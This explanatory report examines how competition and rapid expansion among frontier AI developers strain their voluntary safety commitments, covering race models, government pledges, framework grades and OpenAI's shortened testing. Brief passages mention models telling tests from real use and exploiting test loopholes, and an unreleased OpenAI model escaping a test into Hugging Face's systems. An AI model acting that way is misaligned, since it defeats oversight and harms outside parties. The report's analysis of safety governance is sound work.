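# Rapid expansion by AI developers and its effect on their safety commitments

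## What AI developers promise and how a race can weaken it

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. They make safety commitments, which are public promises meant to limit harm from their models. A developer may promise, for example, to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to withhold it from the public until it has adequate safeguards. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the companies that make them compete with one another for users, capital, computing power, government contracts and favourable laws.

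The debate over that competition includes two opposite expectations. One is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because caution would put it behind its rivals. The other is a race to the top, in which safety wins customers, staff or political favour, so rivals copy it. Which one happens depends a good deal on what a company has promised and whether anyone can hold it to that.

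### The developers and how they expand

AI developers need computing power, or compute, to train models, run experiments and answer users' requests. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates compute for five of the largest frontier developers. The unit is one H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. The five developers are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought his start-up xAI.

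| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges overlap so much that outsiders can't be sure who was first. OpenAI's growth is clearer. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew even more, about seventeenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

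Most of the money for this expansion comes from outside the AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected capital spending by the largest cloud firms of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Anthropic's costs for computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in a single quarter, the third of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The developers raise large amounts of outside capital to pay these bills. The trade site Search Engine Land reported a $110 billion funding round at OpenAI in early 2026. *xAI vs OpenAI vs Anthropic* (2026), a comparison on a software vendor's blog and so a weaker source, reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation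 of $965 billion.

Investors who pay those prices expect growth to continue, and so far it has. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of what customers buy through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1.2 billion people a week used ChatGPT in December. OpenAI had hoped to pass one billion early in the year but missed that date as competition slowed its growth, according to US media reports cited in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active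 users* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

Faster releases affect safety most directly, because they leave less time for testing. A developer that delays a release can lose its lead when competitors are close behind. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since January. With that gap, a developer that spent an extra four months on tests would release a model no better than one its customers could already download.

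Governments matter to the developers as customers and as lawmakers. A government contract brings revenue but also a powerful customer with its own views on how it may use the models, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such use. To influence lawmaking, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year before, according to lobbying disclosures added up by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports a far larger sum in election money, more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to political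 groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it that autumn, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. The companies do not all want the same thing from these bills, and some favour more oversight, as POGO points out. The totals therefore reflect how much the companies think is at stake in the law, but they are a poor guide to whether each company wants more oversight or less.

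### Four kinds of promise and who can enforce them

Developers set out many of their commitments in a safety framework, a published policy that states which model capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law, but most remain voluntary. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, considers these voluntary commitments to be what actually governs the most capable AI systems.

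Rost borrows a standard of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens, under which someone outside the company must be able to see what it does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. Commitments to test, to disclose, to hold back and to spend on safety research meet this standard to quite different degrees.

A developer that commits to testing must measure what a model can do before releasing it, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Outsiders learn little about how well the company did this unless it gives them access. Testing is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so even a developer that keeps its promise may miss a dangerous ability. The company's own managers and directors ordinarily enforce the commitment. A government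 institute or private evaluator can run its own tests, but if its access depends on the company's consent, it can only report a failure, not punish it.

Disclosure commitments cover the framework itself, incident reports, and the system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with a release. It is much harder to tell whether a card is accurate than whether one is missing. Regulators have some power to check accuracy, because consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Citing that report, Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that the agency wants marketing materials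 and records of safeguards, a detail that rests on one unnamed source. Such demands gather evidence for a possible lawsuit and do not establish wrongdoing, but they let officials compare a company's advertising with its internal records, which readers of a system card cannot do.

A developer's most expensive promise to keep is usually the one not to train or release a model with certain abilities until it has safeguards to match. In a similar situation in 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues record. The promise is harder to keep when no adequate safeguard exists and a rival is about to release a model.

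Nobody outside an AI company can enforce its promise to hold back unless the promise is also in a law or contract, and the company can rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets the company change its requirements because of what rivals have done. A promise with such a clause may lapse just when keeping it would put the company at the greatest disadvantage.

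The last kind of commitment, to spend on safety research, sets aside money, staff or compute. Checking it takes access to the accounts, which directors have and the public does not. Epoch AI worked out from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users, but the figures do not show safety research separately. A company can also keep its promise in full while the share of its compute that goes to safety shrinks. If a developer had promised a fifth of the compute it held at the end of 2023, and its compute then grew as fast as OpenAI's, the promised amount would be little more than 1% of its total two years later. Researchers on the safety teams would notice and could complain or resign, but they could not force anyone to give them more.

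Signing an agreement with a government does not guarantee that anyone will enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules for now, though *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) says the signatories left open the possibility of legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh on the audits, which could give outsiders information they now lack, but a bad audit report would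 have no legal consequence under the accord.

### The race to the bottom as a model

Competition can lead a company to cut safety even when it acts in good faith. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a small mathematical model in which every team would rather avoid a disaster, yet competition still reduces safety.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with s = 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one. Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0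 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Among companies, e could be high without any hatred if the winner takes nearly the whole market.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under different assumptions about what the teams know. The public-information case, in which every team knows every other team's capability, is closest to today's industry because developers publish benchmark scores and outsiders test released models, although unreleased models stay partly hidden.

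Take the two most capable teams, and call the gap between their capabilities the lead. If the leader has safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by going below s − lead. Its own safety level is its chance of success, so winning that way is worth at most s − lead to it. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The runner-up therefore overtakes when

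s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader can work this out too. It wants as much safety as it can have without giving the runner-up a reason to pass, and since safety cannot exceed 1, it chooses

s = min(1, lead/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance.

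Suppose the leader has capability 0.7, the runner-up has 0.5, and e = 1. Both start out fully safe, with the leader ahead. The runner-up cuts its safety to 0.79, which puts it just in front. The leader responds by cutting to 0.98, the runner-up cuts to 0.77, and so on. Each cut is small and makes sense given the one before. The process stops when the runner-up's safety reaches 0 and the leader's is at 0.2. At e = 0.5, the runner-up stops competing sooner, once the leader's safety has fallen to 0.4. To overtake at that point, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as the 0.4 × 0.5 it already gets if the leader succeeds.

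In the model, the size of the lead depends on chance. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the capabilities of n teams divide that range into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). At e = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so the expected chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1). The table gives this figure and two others that follow from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

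| Teams | Capabilities public, e = 1 | Capabilities public, e = 0.5 | Capabilities unknown to all, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 67% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 80% |

In the model, danger rises with the enmity between teams and with the number of teams, because a crowded field leaves the leader a smaller margin. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself (last column). This complicates commitments to disclose, because a system card reports capabilities as well as safeguards, and knowledge of capabilities makes the race closer in the model.

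These percentages depend on how much skill counts relative to risk-taking, and the capability range of 0 to 1 is arbitrary, so they are not forecasts. If capabilities run from 0 to 2 instead, the figure for two teams at e = 1 falls from 67% to 42%, the same improvement as from halving enmity. One can reasonably take from the model the direction of these effects and the fact that a closer race makes the winner less safe even when nobody wants that.

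### The race to the top

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, sets out the usual economic argument for expecting the opposite. If buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, they will pay more for a safer product or avoid a less safe one, so a company that thinks far enough ahead will invest in safety to increase its profits.

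The race model can accommodate this with one change. The change is this text's own and does not come from Armstrong and colleagues. Let buyers return a share b of what safety costs, through extra sales or higher prices, so that a team's score becomes c − (1 − b)s. To overtake, the runner-up must now go below the leader's safety by more than lead/(1 − b), where before it had to go below by more than the lead. The rest of the derivation runs as it did, and the leader chooses

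s = min(1, lead/((1 − b)e)).

At b = 0.5, the leader's safety doubles, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, it rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and at b = 0.8 it reaches 1, which is complete safety. Because b and e enter the formula together, buyers returning half the cost of safety has the same effect as halving enmity. The table's column for e = 0.5 therefore also gives the expected risk for b = 0.5 at e = 1.

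So b matters a great deal, and Askell and colleagues give reasons to think it may be small for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot judge aircraft software, and developers themselves have trouble measuring how safe a model is. Much of the harm from a failure would fall on people who never bought the product, and buyers have little reason to pay to protect them.

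When a company uses safety as a selling point, buyers who cannot check how safe its products are may reward the claim alone. The company then gets the extra sales whatever level of safety it chooses, so it faces the same pressure to cut safety as before. The reward can offset that pressure only if it depends on something that customers, or someone they trust, can verify.

### What the model leaves out, and the case for cooperation

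The model's biggest omission is law. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain a lot from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. In effect, these forces raise the minimum level of safety. In the model, if the law barred every team from going below s = 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 at e = 1 could run at 0.7 instead of 0.2, because the runner-up could not go below 0.5. (This calculation, too, is an addition to the original paper.) In *AI arms race*, on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested to Armstrong a version of the model with a government regulator.

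The same discussion includes the point that a system may need to be safe in some respects to work at all. With present-day models, research that makes a model follow instructions reliably is safety work that also improves the product, so safety and capability can rise together. The modeled trade-off applies to other safety measures, such as waiting for tests to finish or declining to sell a profitable capability.

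The model leaves out reputation because its teams race only once. Real developers release one AI system after another, and Askell and colleagues think the race may have no finish line. A company that causes a scandal one year faces the same customers and regulators the next. Being first may also be worth less than the model assumes, since followers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Many employees care what their products do to people. They may learn of a broken promise before anyone else does, and they can take their skills to a competitor. It is hard to say in general how much these pressures restrain a company, but they are weakest against the catastrophe that the model is about, because customers can't punish a company after a catastrophe by shopping elsewhere and courts can't collect more in damages than it owns.

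Askell and colleagues treat the race as a collective action problem. The companies would all be better off if they all kept to an acceptable level of safety, but each expects to gain by dropping below it. Cooperating, in their sense, means not cutting safety to compete, and companies that cooperate can still compete on research and products. They think cooperation is more likely when developers trust one another, when all of them would gain a lot from mutual restraint, and when all would lose heavily if it broke down. They also think it is more likely when a company that cheats would gain little and a company that keeps its word would lose little as a result.

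A unilateral commitment binds a company whatever its competitors do, so it gives the company no protection against a rival that cheats. A competitor clause reduces this risk by letting the company relax its commitment if a rival defects, but one defection can then release all the other companies. The remedies that Askell and colleagues propose include joint work on shared research problems, stronger incentives to meet safety standards, and opening more of AI development to outside oversight. Oversight can help developers verify their rivals' restraint, which gives them less reason to assume that others will cut safety measures and to do so first.

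## Promises made to governments in 2023 and 2024, and how far they were kept

### Eight commitments to the White House

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight more that signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

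The table lists the eight promises and the 16 companies' average score on each in a later study of their public conduct. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models before release, partly with independent experts | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments, researchers and one another | 53% |
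| Protect unreleased model weights from theft and leaks | 17% or 23% |
| Help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | 92% |
| Report models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | 64% |
| Give priority to research on risks to society | 55% |
| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | 35% |

The White House commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story that PBS carried on the day they were announced.

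The commitments also applied only to some models, and the White House changed which ones between the two rounds. The July commitments covered generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September, the threshold became the signatory's own most powerful model. Under the July wording, a company behind the industry leaders could release its most powerful model yet without having to report on it. Neither wording clearly covers a new model that is weaker than one already on sale, which became important when OpenAI released GPT-4.1.

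### Scoring the companies' public conduct

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) produced the scores in the table for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A yes required evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76% of them. The team settled the rest by discussion.

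OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two of the three available points, Amazon and Google earned one, and nearly all the others earned none. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir gets full marks in the results table and zero in the text. The high score for watermarking overstates compliance, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

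All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations. This is roughly what one would expect if buyers pay for capability and cannot judge safety.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that kept a promise without publicizing it scores the same as one that broke it, and apart from their commitment to public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. They also have a reason to keep weight security measures private, since details could help someone steal the weights. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't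 show whether a company did anything it would not have done without the promise.

### The Seoul commitments

The next round of promises came on 21 May 2024, when 16 companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not, it would, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

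*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI, lists twelve signatories that published a framework and six that did not.

| Outcome | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
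| Did not publish one | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| On neither list | IBM, Samsung Electronics | |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, and most of the others published theirs by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and released its final version in August, six months late. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. So ten of the first 16 companies produced the promised document, and the agreement set no penalty for those that didn't.

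### Gemini 2.5 Pro: the model before the model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and advertised it as ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, considered the model almost certainly covered by the White House commitments. Google's claim to lead the field makes that hard to dispute.

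On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, gave the news site TechCrunch another explanation. She said the release was "experimental", a limited one meant to collect feedback, and that Google would publish a model card once the model was ready for production. But TIME later pointed out that Google had already given the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. The company had posted that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

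The first card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with specific results, including "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the letter's signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the governments and other outsiders that test each model, with dates. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had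 tested the model, but it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

Both sets of commitments require public reporting but set no deadline, so Google can argue that its report met them despite being nearly five weeks late. Its defence is weaker on the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing its models. Reporters asked about government testing in April, and Google did not give a full answer until August.

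The cause of the delay is less clear. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies that miss such basic commitments are "releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush". The "asap" post shows that Google was in a hurry to distribute the model. But if the tests were finished before release, as Google maintained, it could have published a summary without slowing the launch much. Low priority would explain the missing card just as well as lack of time. OpenAI had also published late, releasing a safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after the tool came out that February.

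### GPT-4.1: no system card at all

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, while Google's card was still missing. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson said there would be no system card because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI did have stronger systems. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that the company also argued the model "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting".

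Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, replied that the model's improved performance made a report more necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called system cards the industry's main tool for describing its safety tests and noted that no law required them.

In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers, and a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, became the default for everyone. An OpenAI researcher said users had asked for GPT-4.1. Around the same time, the company opened a website with safety results for its models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports mostly good results for GPT-4.1. The model scored 0.99 out of 1 on standard tests of refusing harmful requests. But it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), behind OpenAI's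 o3 and GPT-4o mini. Developers had already been building on the model for a month and would have wanted to know about this weakness.

OpenAI's explanation fits the Seoul text, which defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It also fits the White House text if "current industry frontier" moves forward as models improve. If the frontier is instead fixed at its July 2023 level, that of GPT-4, OpenAI owed a report. The first reading is more natural, and under it OpenAI broke no promise. The promise itself is flawed, because it allows a company to release a model to hundreds of millions of people without a report as long as the company also has a better model.

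### How graders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded the text of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "may consider". For the Future of Life Institute's broader assessment, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety tests, harms to users and whistleblower protection, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

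| Company | SaferAI: framework text, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: framework, 2026 | Future of Life Institute: overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| Nvidia | 16% | – | – |
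| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | F | F (0.33) |

Both graders have interests that could affect their grades. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which it then ranked third. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a small part of its grade measures agreement with its aims.

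SaferAI's percentages are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would still score only 51%, but that is nearly three times the median of 18%, so most companies could improve a lot by borrowing from their rivals. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

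Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all received higher framework grades in the 2026 index than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Yet the 2026 reviewers found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Both findings can be true because a framework can become more detailed while its most demanding promise becomes weaker. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

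### Do size and speed predict the scores?

Large companies do not reliably score well. Apple came last in the White House study, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, and SaferAI gave Microsoft and Amazon about half of Anthropic's mark. The five developers whose compute Epoch AI estimated rank in the same order by compute at the end of 2025 as by the Future of Life Institute's overall score, except that Anthropic is third by compute and first by score. This is only weak evidence that developers with more compute score better, because with five companies, chance alone would produce a match at least that close about 12% of the time.

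The companies' scores differ more clearly by date of signing. In the study of the White House commitments, the July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better, since some later signatories hardly develop models.

The data don't show whether the speed of releases affected how well companies kept their promises, because none of these gradings measures how often a company releases models. The two disputes of 2025 don't help much, because Google and OpenAI both rank near the top. A proper test would compare, across many companies, how quickly each one was releasing models with the delay between each major release and its safety report.

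### What California made compulsory

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the main Seoul promise a legal requirement. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights, which companies had disclosed least about. These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

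A developer must also publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and a large developer must include the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card published 22 days after the release of a covered model would be late. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company can no longer excuse a missing report by pointing to a stronger model. The requirement does not apply to models below that threshold, however many people use them.

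Other promises remain voluntary under SB 53, including outside testing, rewards for finding flaws, and watermarks. The law also lets each company choose its own thresholds. A company must follow its own framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Breaking the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI's revenue is more than $40 billion a year, or over $1 million every 15 minutes.

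## OpenAI's testing times and its clause on competitors

### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023, sixteen days before it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, its head of alignment research.

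OpenAI's commitment was one of the few on safety to contain a number, but it was ambiguous. OpenAI did not say whether the team would have a fifth of the machines for all four years or a total equal to one year's use of a fifth of them. Spread evenly over the four years, the second amount comes to about 5% a year. Either way, the fifth was of OpenAI's compute in 2023, not of its far larger later total.

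In May 2024 the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that the team had never received close to a fifth and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. His sources were anonymous, but Leike had just resigned and written publicly that his team had at times struggled to get compute. He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week without making similar criticisms. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

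OpenAI probably did not keep the promise, though it has never published figures that would settle the matter. It could argue that the four years had barely begun and that most of the compute was to come later, but by then it had no Superalignment team to give it to. Leike's account suggests that OpenAI put products first, but doesn't show how much this was because of competitors and how much because of its own ambitions.

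Others later left OpenAI, including Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers. When he left in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded his team, which had advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for such AI.

### From months of testing to days

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, it ran the tests for catastrophic risks in one week, according to the Washington Post. Employees told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the week was enough but not the best way to work. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful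 for staff.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testing times had shrunk further. Eight people familiar with the process said staff and outside groups now had days for assessments that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, OpenAI's next major model. One of them thought demand for the technology was making OpenAI want to release it faster. Another person, who had tested GPT-4, recalled that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work.

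OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the newspaper's story, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) argued that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up. Automated tests would run on every covered model, and experts would carry out slower "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

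Automation can save time on known questions. A set of hacking problems that takes people a week may take a computer one night. But automated tests cover only what their designers thought of, and presumably nobody had known to look for the capabilities that GPT-4's testers found after two months. Under the new framework, an internal committee decides when a deep dive is needed, so this slower testing may not happen for every release.

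The framework also treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, points out that OpenAI adds no safety margin to allow for this. With a margin, a company could test quickly and still be fairly safe, because it would act well before a model's scores reached the danger level.

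In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### The Preparedness Framework of April 2025

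OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas and sets two thresholds in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
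|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one from start to finish with laboratory tools |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
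| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research fully, or for several months makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 |

A model that reaches High in any area needs stronger protection against theft. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, such as refusals, monitoring or checks on who the users are. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against acting harmfully itself when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the protection against theft.

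At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The 2025 text does not specify these safeguards. OpenAI says there that it will halt further development until it has specified them, and that it expects to update the framework before any of its models becomes that capable.

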